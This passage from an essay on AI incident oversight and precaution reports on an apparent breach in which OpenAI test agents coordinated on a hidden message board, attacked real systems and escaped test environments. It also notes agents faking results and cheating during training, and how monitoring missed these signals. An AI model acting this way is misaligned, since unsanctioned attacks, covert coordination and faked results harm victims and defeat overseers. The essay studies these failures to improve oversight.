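METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files left by the agents. Two of the investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had used the main message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also saw a transcript from 26 June, the day before the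 on-call staff let the test continue, in which an agent reasoned about other agents using the service as a bulletin board. OpenAI had programs that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had used them mainly on internal coding work and much less on research tests like this one.

There is far less evidence about what the people did, and nearly all of it comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR to study the agents, not the company's own investigation, so nobody outside has checked the decisions of May, June and early July. Apart from the transcript of 26 June, everything METR read dates from after those decisions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators say that any important removal is noted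 in the report, but also that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting choices. Because there was so much material, they had one of the two models involved in the attack do much of the reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI's account also doesn't explain why people decided as they did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that it contains essentially no reasoning from any employee. The *Challenger* commission could question Mulloy in public about his thinking. Nobody has published anything similar from the on-call staff of 27 June, so any explanation of why they let the test continue is partly a guess.

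Some of the people who might know more no longer work at OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company dismissed three members of its safety staff around the beginning of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the breach. Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak up.

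Outsiders can't tell whose account of the OpenAI case is right. After *Challenger*, Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, a manager who had refused to sign the launch recommendation and then told the commission about the telephone call. It gave him a senior job again after members of Congress protested. McDonald's case was clearer because everyone could read what he had told the commission. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, staff who don't know them may conclude that talking to investigators is dangerous.

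### Why the signals did not stop the tests

Institutional ignorance best explains why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. In May, one team had seen agents using a message board, and in June the on-call staff had come across one. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. They believed they had found a security hole and closed it.

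This is partly because different specialists know different things. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incident, and that recognising it can take several teams. But the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July seem to have worked in the same area, responding to incidents. If so, one part of the company lost the information within eight days, and bringing in more disciplines would not have been enough.

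The July failure also resembles one of Turner's decoys. Security staff know what to do when an intruder takes over a server, and they dealt with the takeover in two days, but nobody had a procedure for agents that leave one another notes. When staff rebuilt the service, they also happened to erase the message board, which was what most needed explaining.

Normalisation of deviance is the weakest of these explanations for the decision of 27 June, unless it turns out that staff had let similar tests continue before. The on-call staff may have seen the alert as ordinary once they had traced it to a hacking test, since such a test is supposed to look like hacking. But Vaughan described a slower process, in which engineers examined one departure after another, recorded why it was acceptable, and judged the next by it. OpenAI describes a single decision, by people who may not have known what the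 other team saw in May. The agents had been misbehaving for weeks, and the company later found that some kinds of cheating had become more common during training. However, it found most of this by going back through old records after the breach, so staff could not have got used to most of it before then.

There is clearer evidence of competing goals, though from an earlier stage. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the breach. They were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said the company added no further precautions.

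If the executives' only answer was the release date, they discounted the warning, because a release date gives them a reason to want it to be wrong but has no bearing on whether it is. Acting on the warning was probably the most valuable of the missed opportunities, since better monitoring could have brought the later signals to more people's attention. The *Times* journalists saw the messages, but readers have only a short summary of them, and the employees are anonymous. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the article, reports that OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for reporting them. He added that it needed to improve faster.

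The schedule may have influenced the on-call staff in June or the leaders who restarted the tests in July, but nothing published so far shows that it did. The tests resumed only a day after the rebuilt service came online, which suggests some hurry, but the leaders also thought they had solved the problem.

### Whether the signals looked alarming at the time

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than the company did. An earlier response might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The result could easily have been the same if the on-call staff had stopped one test on 27 June without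 working out what the messages meant.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff had already investigated, or how many of those were harmless. A tool that monitors models while they practise hacking may well raise many. If all the earlier alerts had been harmless, the on-call staff had some reason to expect that this one would be too.

But staff need a very long record of harmless alerts before they can be confident that alerts are safe to ignore. After *n* alerts without a disaster, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3% after 100 alerts. If a breach costs a company 1,000 times as much as pausing a test for a day, pausing is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a breach. Staff would need about 3,000 harmless alerts to be confident that the chance was smaller than that.

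The figure of 1,000 is made up, and in June the staff would probably have guessed a much lower number. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking on its own initiative, so the staff had no earlier disaster to compare it with. They would also have had to consider that a company that pauses for every alert may never finish a test.

But staff had investigated the alert of 27 June and found agents using a channel that nobody had meant to give them. The useful comparison is therefore with earlier alerts that had led to a similar discovery, and there may have been very few of those. Anyone who also knew that agents had reached the internet in May would have had good grounds to stop the test and find out what was going on. The on-call staff may have made a reasonable decision given what they knew, even though the company as a whole had enough evidence for a better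 one.

OpenAI has since changed its policy and now expects staff to pause work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Before both shuttle accidents, the burden of proof was instead on the worried engineers, who had to prove that there was a danger.

### Other companies

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that within weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests, and Google later disclosed break-ins too. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models had been told they were in a simulation but had access to the real internet because of a configuration error.

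According to 杨, the companies did not know about the attacks when they happened. One reason for so many discoveries in one summer may be that several companies' models became good enough at hacking at about the same time. That would explain why the attacks happened, but not why the companies missed them. As with asbestos and BSE, few people seem to have looked for the harm until someone else found it.

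Outsiders relied largely on the companies for information. The Next Web points out that European reporting rules may not have covered the OpenAI model that did most of the hacking, because it was never on the market. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The *Times* article mentions more than ten incidents at OpenAI and says the company had the most. OpenAI's agents may behave worse than other companies' agents, or the company may have searched its records more thoroughly.

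## What AI incident databases show and miss

Each company chooses what to publish about the harm its AI systems do, so nobody can use these reports to compare harm across companies. Two public databases try to collect cases from everywhere. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers and human editors, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor depends mostly on software that scans the news.

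### How cases get in

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, but most reports come from a small group. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named people had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most of these people passed on news stories they happened to read. An editor then decides whether a report describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or doesn't qualify.

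*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a meaningful part. Editors must be able to identify a specific event, and they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not investigate whether the allegation is true.

An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't, though engineers might learn just as much from it.

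Editors file hazards without a specific event as "issues", separately from incidents. These include security flaws that nobody has exploited and studies that report a pattern without identifiable cases. Herbert Needleman's study of lead in children's teeth would have been an issue, because a child's loss of a few IQ points is not a specific event. The message board that OpenAI's staff found in June 2026 would probably have been an issue too, if anyone had reported it. The count of incidents therefore leaves out many early warnings.

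The OECD's monitor needs far less human work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes a great deal, because it counts anything that could plausibly lead to harm as a hazard. It lists a general warning from Elon Musk, dated 2 December 2026, that AI could wipe out humanity. The OECD had already logged a similar warning from him in October, along with plans for a data centre in Nova Scotia. The monitor also includes real events that few people outside the area would have heard of, such as a fake picture of a five-legged bear that set off an emergency alert in a Romanian town.

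| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Reports from volunteers, mostly news articles | Automatic news feed |
| **Who sorts the cases** | Human editors | Language models |
| **What counts** | Alleged harm or near harm from a specific event | Harm (incident) or an event that could plausibly lead to it (hazard) |
| **Size in 2026** | 1,597 incidents (27 July) | About 19,565 incidents and hazards (early December) |

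More than a third of the OECD's entries in the spring of 2026 were hazards. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined both databases with a third, AIAAIC. Removing hazards and merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026.

### Which harms go missing

A harm reaches either database only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and tells someone whose account the database picks up. The case must then fit the database's definition. Mengesha and colleagues treat these as six successive filters. If half of all cases passed each filter, only 1 in 64 would get through all six. Nobody knows the real pass rates, and they must vary widely. An American chatbot's shocking answer can be in the news within hours, but if a lender outside the English-speaking world uses software that unfairly marks down everyone in certain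 postcodes, it may replace the software before anyone spots the pattern.

Even a case that made the local news can take years to enter an incident database. In October 2022 police arrested a lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, for using a licence-plate reading system to follow his estranged wife. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page lists his case among the additions of September 2026, near one about a Californian officer who had misused the same company's system. Listing the two local crime stories together helps readers see that they might have a common cause.

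Slow harms are harder for incident databases to capture. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion rarely produces an event that anyone can report. The study also found no child's own account in the records, which all came through journalists, lawyers, regulators or companies.

The databases count some events more than once. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. A death can therefore appear again when the family sues and when the case settles.

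Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and articles about general trends left one case from 2024 and three from 2025. The much smaller AI Incident Database returned 12 matches for 2025: six individual cases, three safety tests and three entries about wider patterns, including one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Counting the people affected instead of the entries would raise that total from 12 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

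The cause of a recorded harm is often in dispute. In December 2026 the OECD's monitor classed a lawsuit against Google as an incident. The parents who sued say that the company's AI tools in schools weaken their children's critical thinking. "Incident" is supposed to mean that harm has happened, but this harm had only been alleged in court. The AI Incident Database usually puts "allegedly" or "reportedly" in the titles of such entries, but a researcher who simply counts the entries loses the distinction between alleged and established harm.

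### Counts without use

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and what share of the harm gets reported. If use triples, harm per use halves and the share reported doubles, the number of recorded incidents will triple (3 × ½ × 2) even though each use has become safer.

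The share of incidents that gets reported also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, points out that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine, and suggests that the second effect is much stronger. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that could happen just because newspapers are printing more stories about AI companies' profits.

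Self-driving cars are an exception, because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes and some companies publish their mileage. Reported crashes with injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Waymo, the largest operator, doubled its lifetime mileage in seven months, from 100 million miles in July 2025 to 200 million in February 2026, so the rise in crashes is not evidence that the cars have become more dangerous.

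Mengesha and colleagues attempted a similar comparison for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that Americans had 4 million conversations with chatbots seeking help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. On these figures, the number of bad responses rose while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

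Most of this rests on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues applied the company's 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning or intent to every month of both years and to other companies' chatbots, so the rise to 12 million reflects only the growth in users. The fall in bad responses also comes from OpenAI's own tests of its newer models. The researchers acknowledge these assumptions, and they estimate only a 59% chance that use grew while each conversation became less harmful. Their method is sound, but for most uses of AI, nobody outside the companies has the data to apply it.

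### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must describe important risks in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can be held liable for misleading statements. These filings might therefore reveal what the news leaves out.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested whether company filings mention incidents that are already public. They matched 307 cases from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies, with Alphabet and Meta accounting for more than half. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following twelve months. The reports specifically identified only four incidents. At most seven, or 2.3%, had any substantive disclosure, even counting filings that mentioned only a resulting lawsuit or investigation.

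Most of those seven had cost the company money or brought it legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million in costs related to restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. The seven included none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

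For 278 of the 307 incidents, the companies' filings discussed the technology or the type of harm in general terms, so an investor could learn that AI carries risks without learning that one of them had already happened. The filings covered both the technology and the type of harm for only 84 of those incidents.

Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their results do not show that any company broke disclosure rules. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident that hurts somebody may not matter to investors in a company worth a trillion dollars. No general American rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period. They may have told investors in other ways, such as on earnings calls, which the study did not cover. Because every case came from a database built from news reports, the study can't show how companies treat incidents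 that never become public.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings from before and after each one to see whether the companies had warned investors about the relevant type of risk. The filings covered that type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's annual filings from before and after the changes do not mention that type of risk. Investors can lose money when a product fails, but they have no similar reason to notice harm to the readers and publishers of Turkish news. Diffuse harm therefore tends to be missing from both the filings and the databases.

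### How drug regulators find a signal

Drug regulators have worked with similarly poor data for decades. Doctors and patients report only some suspected side effects, and regulators often don't know how many people took the drug. They can still check whether a particular side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The *proportional reporting ratio* is the side effect's share of reports about that drug divided by its share of reports about all other drugs.

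Suppose a regulator has 2,100 reports, 100 of them about one product.

| | Reports of this harm | Reports of other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This product** | 12 (*a*) | 88 (*b*) | 100 |
| **All other products** | 60 (*c*) | 1,940 (*d*) | 2,000 |

The harm accounts for 12% of the reports on this product and 3% of the reports on the others:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 0.12 ÷ 0.03 = 4

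With so few reports, the difference might be chance. The usual check is a chi-squared test, here with a correction for small numbers, where N is the total of 2,100:

χ² = N × (|ad − bc| − N/2)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

= 2,100 × (18,000 − 1,050)² ÷ (100 × 2,000 × 72 × 2,028) ≈ 20.7

The statistician Stephen Evans and his colleagues proposed three thresholds in 2001: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. The example passes all three, so a regulator would look into it.

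Evans and his colleagues tried this method on 15 new drugs in Britain and got 481 signals. They judged that 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation. The method is good at finding possible side effects worth checking, but it can't show which ones the drugs caused.

The ratio compares shares of reports, and nobody has counted the users, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the product makes the harm four times as likely. If a product doubled every kind of harm, each kind would keep its share of reports and the ratio would stay at 1. A high ratio can also reflect who uses the product. Reports about an antidepressant will often mention suicide because depressed people take it, and the same could be true of a chatbot that appeals to lonely people.

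Publicity alone can create a signal. Suppose only 3 of the 100 reports had described the harm, giving a ratio of 1. A television programme about the product then prompts ten more users to report that harm. Now 13 of the 110 reports describe it, the ratio is 3.9 and chi-squared is about 21.7, although the product has harmed nobody new. Publicity about a competitor can also hide a signal. In the original example, 200 extra reports of the same harm about other products would lower the ratio from 4 to about 1.

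In 2007, New Zealand patients began receiving a new version of a common thyroid pill that looked different but had the same active ingredient. The psychologist Kate Faasse and her colleagues found that the authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years, then more than 1,400 in 18 months. In a later study, they found that reports of the symptoms mentioned on television increased after the coverage.

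Chatbots have had the same kind of publicity since families began suing over suicides. A regulator who calculated the ratio from the OECD's 77 entries for 2025 would mostly measure how often newspapers covered the same few deaths.

### What the method would need in AI

A pharmacist can usually tell which drug a patient took, but a news story about a chatbot may not name the product, and few include the version the person used. The version can matter a great deal. OpenAI began withdrawing its overly flattering update to GPT-4o after three days, so a database that recorded only "ChatGPT" would mix reports about that update with reports about every other version. The OECD's search page has filters for industry, type of harm and how independently a system acts, but none for the model or version. The AI Incident Database has a field for the product or model, which editors fill in when they know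 it. Editors are sensibly not allowed to guess the developer, but this leaves some entries without one.

The type of use matters because it determines the right comparison group. Tesla accounts for 36 of the 307 incidents in the securities study. Comparing Tesla with all other companies in such a sample would probably produce a strong signal for physical injury, simply because cars, unlike search engines, can run people over. Tesla's driving software should be compared with other driving software, and a companion chatbot with other companion chatbots.

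Comparing one year with the next also requires categories of harm that stay the same. Atherton and McGregor warn that counts in the AI Incident Database can change when editors clean up old tags. Their October 2026 guide added terms for AI agents and coding assistants, and a researcher who searched for those terms might conclude that the problems began in 2026. The OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match.

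*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's cases into established categories of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues coded all 9,001 of their incidents by company, type of risk and who was harmed. Their main language model agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents. It also agreed closely with a second model, but both were versions of Claude and might make the same mistakes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. This resembles the proportional method, but it compares themes with each other over time rather than comparing products.

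Anyone could now use the data from Allmendinger and colleagues to calculate a ratio for each company and type of risk. These ratios would give an investigator a useful list of questions, but they would partly reflect what journalists like to write about each company, and they could not identify a faulty version of a model.

More detailed categories would leave very few cases in each. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new entries in the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026, some of them about older events. Dividing these among ten products and the 24 types of risk that Allmendinger and colleagues used would give 240 combinations, averaging fewer than half a case each. Some combinations would still reach the threshold of three cases, but mostly for products and harms that were already in the news.

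The databases also contain little that would help anyone follow up a signal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. Developers can collect all of this for their own systems. When a user complains through an app, the company can often tell which version produced the answer and what the user was trying to do. Each week, it could compare complaints about a new version with those about the previous one. Publicity would distort that comparison too, but the company would at least have the complaints that arrived before the first news story.

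## The argument over how much proof to require

Suppose a company's weekly comparison turns up a cluster of complaints about its new chatbot. The cause might be a fault in the model or just chance, and the company has to respond before it knows which. It could investigate, warn users or withdraw the chatbot, and it would need much better evidence to withdraw it than to investigate. People have argued for decades about how much evidence regulators should have before they restrict chemicals and medicines, and since 2024 they have had a similar argument about AI.

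### A threshold for acting

A simple rule from decision theory shows how the evidence required depends on the measure. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, *C* the cost of a protective measure, and *e* the share of the loss that the measure would prevent. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting costs C for certain, plus p(1 − e)L for the harm that gets through. Acting is therefore cheaper when

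C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C ÷ (e × L)

It makes sense to act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent.

If a measure costs 1, in any unit, and would prevent 80% of a loss of 50, it would avert a loss of 40. The threshold for acting is therefore a 1 in 40, or 2.5%, chance that the warning is true. A government that acted on forty such warnings would break even if only one were true, because it would spend 40 and avert a loss of 40. If the measure cost 10, the threshold would rise to 25%, or one true warning in every four.

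| Cost of acting | Loss if nobody acts | Share prevented | Threshold | False alarms at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80% | 2.5% | 39 in 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 20% | 10% | 9 in 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 80% | 25% | 3 in 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 80% | None | Never worthwhile |

A long run of false alarms therefore does not prove that regulators are too nervous. Mazur judged 42% of the warnings in his sample mistaken, but that share would not rule out even the measure that costs 10. Both calculated thresholds are low on the European Environment Agency's scale of proof, and 2.5% falls in the same band as fire insurance.

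The cost of a measure has to include all its harmful effects, but the swine flu memo treated an unnecessary vaccination only as wasted money. If false alarms make people less likely to heed the next warning, that is a cost too. The rule also ignores whether the same people bear the cost and the loss. Oil companies and car makers would have borne most of the cost of giving up leaded petrol in 1925, while its continued use harmed children. The European Environment Agency therefore wants decision-makers to consider how the costs of being wrong fall on different groups and generations.

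The hardest quantity to estimate is usually *p*, the chance of harm. Officials can partly get round this by calculating the threshold first and then deciding only whether *p* is above it. If the threshold is 2.5%, they don't need to know whether *p* is 5% or 30%. This doesn't work for extreme losses. If a measure would avert a loss a million times its cost, the threshold is one in a million, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion danger. Anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can then justify almost any precaution.

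### The case against precaution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle, under which nobody may do something that could cause serious harm until they have shown that it is safe. He argues that holding back can also cause serious harm. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, and a regulator that blocks a new medicine leaves some patients untreated. If the principle applies to these choices too, as he thinks it must, it forbids both building a reactor and not building it, so it can't guide anyone.

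Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice only some of the risks. They worry more about new dangers than familiar ones, and more about losing what they have than about missing out on something better. A regulator might ban a chatbot for people in distress because it could encourage self-harm, and never hear from the people it would have helped.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made a different argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He assumed that nobody can foresee most of a new technology's dangers. If so, a government that tries to prevent every danger people can imagine will spend most of its effort on ones that never arrive, and will still miss some that do. He also thought that people learn what is dangerous mainly by trial and error, so a rule that allows no trial without a guarantee against error stops them from learning. He preferred resilience, the ability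 to cope with trouble and recover from it, because money, knowledge and good hospitals help with dangers that nobody predicted. He accepted that anticipation works better when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

Precaution can also delay benefits. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND compared two policies for self-driving cars. One allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than human drivers, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The first policy saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades. These modelled results assume that regulators can tell when a car is 10% safer. The decision rule can account for delayed benefits by counting them as part of the cost of precaution. If a safety requirement costs 1 in paperwork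 and 9 in lost benefits, its total cost is 10, and the threshold in the earlier example rises from 2.5% to 25%.

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, also argues that precaution can distort regulators' priorities, give them an excuse to protect domestic firms, and stifle innovation. It recommends regulating particular uses of AI case by case instead of setting general rules for models. These are fair warnings about how governments might misuse the principle, but a government that wanted to protect its own firms could also do so with a biased estimate of costs and benefits.

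### Weaker versions, proportion and irreversibility

Defenders of precaution reply to Sunstein that few of them hold the principle he attacks, and he agrees that weaker versions are sensible. Under the European Environment Agency's own definition, decision-makers should take into account "the pros and cons of action and inaction", so they have to consider the harm from coal as well as the risk from a nuclear reactor. But this version of the principle gives much less guidance. It mainly means that officials should not wait for certainty. That is still worth saying, because Robert Kehoe persuaded the American government to wait for near-certainty about the harm from leaded petrol.

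Sunstein's argument also proves less than it seems to about strong precaution. Nobody can apply a strong principle to every choice at once, but governments do apply one to particular products. American drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the country's drug regulator, held up the sedative thalidomide because she wanted more data on its safety. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drug caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, most of them in countries that had approved it. This success shows that a government can put the burden of proof on the manufacturer without paralysing itself, but it doesn't show that the American standard is right, because the same requirement has also delayed good medicines.

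A second reply is that precautions should be in proportion to the evidence and the possible harm. The European Commission adopted this principle in its 2000 policy, which also requires officials to review a measure when new evidence arrives. The decision rule supports the principle, because having a decent milder measure available raises the standard of proof for a drastic one. Suppose a ban costs 10 and averts a loss of 40, and a warning label costs 1 and averts a loss of 15. The label is worthwhile once the probability of harm passes 6.7% (1 ÷ 15). The ban would be worthwhile above 25% if it were the only choice, but it beats the label only above 36%, because it costs 9 more and averts a further loss of 25 (9 ÷ 25).

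Irreversible harm is the most serious problem for Wildavsky's argument for trial and error. People can learn from an error only if it shows up soon and they can stop further damage. Asbestos diseases appeared so late that employers had exposed several generations of workers before anyone could see the error. Sunstein accepts that governments may need special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

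Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a medicine. The case for caution is strongest when a government can undo a delay but not the thing it delays. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, points out that developers cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on its own computers. If it had published the weights, people could still be using that version. So a developer that is unsure about a model has more reason to delay publishing its weights than to delay offering it through an app.

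Aviation gives some support to both sides. Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation for much of the fall in fatal accident risk, from 1 in 25,000 departures in the United States and Canada in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million in the United States or Europe in recent years. Better engines and instruments must account for some of the fall. Many of the rules came from crash investigations, which is learning by trial and error, but it took regulators to make every airline apply the lessons from one airline's crash.

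The two camps disagree less than they seem to about dangers nobody has foreseen. Wildavsky wanted resilience against them. The European Environment Agency recommends long-term monitoring and a variety of adaptable technologies, so that an unexpected problem with one does less damage. A company that relies on several AI models instead of one would be following both Wildavsky's advice and the agency's.

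### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments also have to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol fits the second half of this very well. Giving it up would have been fairly easy in 1925, when it had been on sale for only two years, but when the American government began phasing it out in the 1970s, the process took more than twenty years. It fits the first half less well, because Yandell Henderson foresaw the harm but couldn't prove it. For many of the hazards in the European Environment Agency's collection, someone gave a warning while change was still fairly easy, so the standard of proof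 mattered more than a lack of foresight.

Eguiluz and colleagues point out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could correct cheaply if they turned out to be mistakes. Eguiluz and colleagues' main example of this approach is the European Union's AI Act, which provides for "regulatory sandboxes" where developers test a system under official supervision before selling it. Officials can stop a test that endangers people. A sandbox should catch faults that appear quickly among a few users, but it would probably miss a slow, diffuse harm such as a small rise in depression.

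AI makes the period of easy control unusually short. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years to pass and put into effect. A few models already support services in healthcare, finance and education, so correcting a fault in one model can disrupt all three sectors. Early rules can also go out of date. Several governments decided which models to regulate by how much computing was used to train them, and developers then found ways to improve their models by using more computing when the models answer questions.

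### The call for a high standard

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes such as mass casualties. Opponents said nobody had shown that AI models could cause such catastrophes. On 24 September, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argued that "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. Newsom vetoed the bill five days later, saying that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

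Their main reason was that people understood AI's risks poorly, and a major law aimed at a misunderstood risk might do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing technology. If a chatbot gives someone poison-making instructions that they could have found with a search engine, its marginal risk is small, even if the answer looks alarming.

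They did not explain how strong the evidence should be, or which policies count as highly committal. Their demand for strong evidence is reasonable for burdensome measures, but it can't be a general rule for catastrophic risks, because less evidence is needed to justify action when the possible loss is very large. Marginal risk also has to include scale, since a model that makes a crime only slightly easier could still do great harm if a million people use it.

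The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen signatories, and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should rely on resilience to deal with catastrophic risks. They oppose "nonproliferation", the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Instead, they propose measures such as protecting democratic institutions, giving governments more technical expertise, helping software developers use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and making AI widely available for defence.

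Narayanan and Kapoor develop their objection to nonproliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), arguing that such a policy is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If one powerful model leaks, or a developer in another country builds an equivalent, the protection fails everywhere. By contrast, a company that checks orders for dangerous DNA can stop a would-be attacker whichever model they used. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that extraordinary measures restrict people over harm that nobody has demonstrated, burden people who aren't directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal processes of government.

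This is Wildavsky's argument with better examples, and it has the same weakness. Governments have to pay for resilience before a disaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been reluctant to do so. Rules for a handful of AI companies are easier to justify politically than improvements to thousands of hospitals and water companies. If governments don't make those improvements, they may have to choose between relying on the rules, which are a brittle defence, and having hardly any defence.

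### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the most direct answer to the call for a high standard of proof. It argues that the existing evidence about AI is skewed, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect some dangers.

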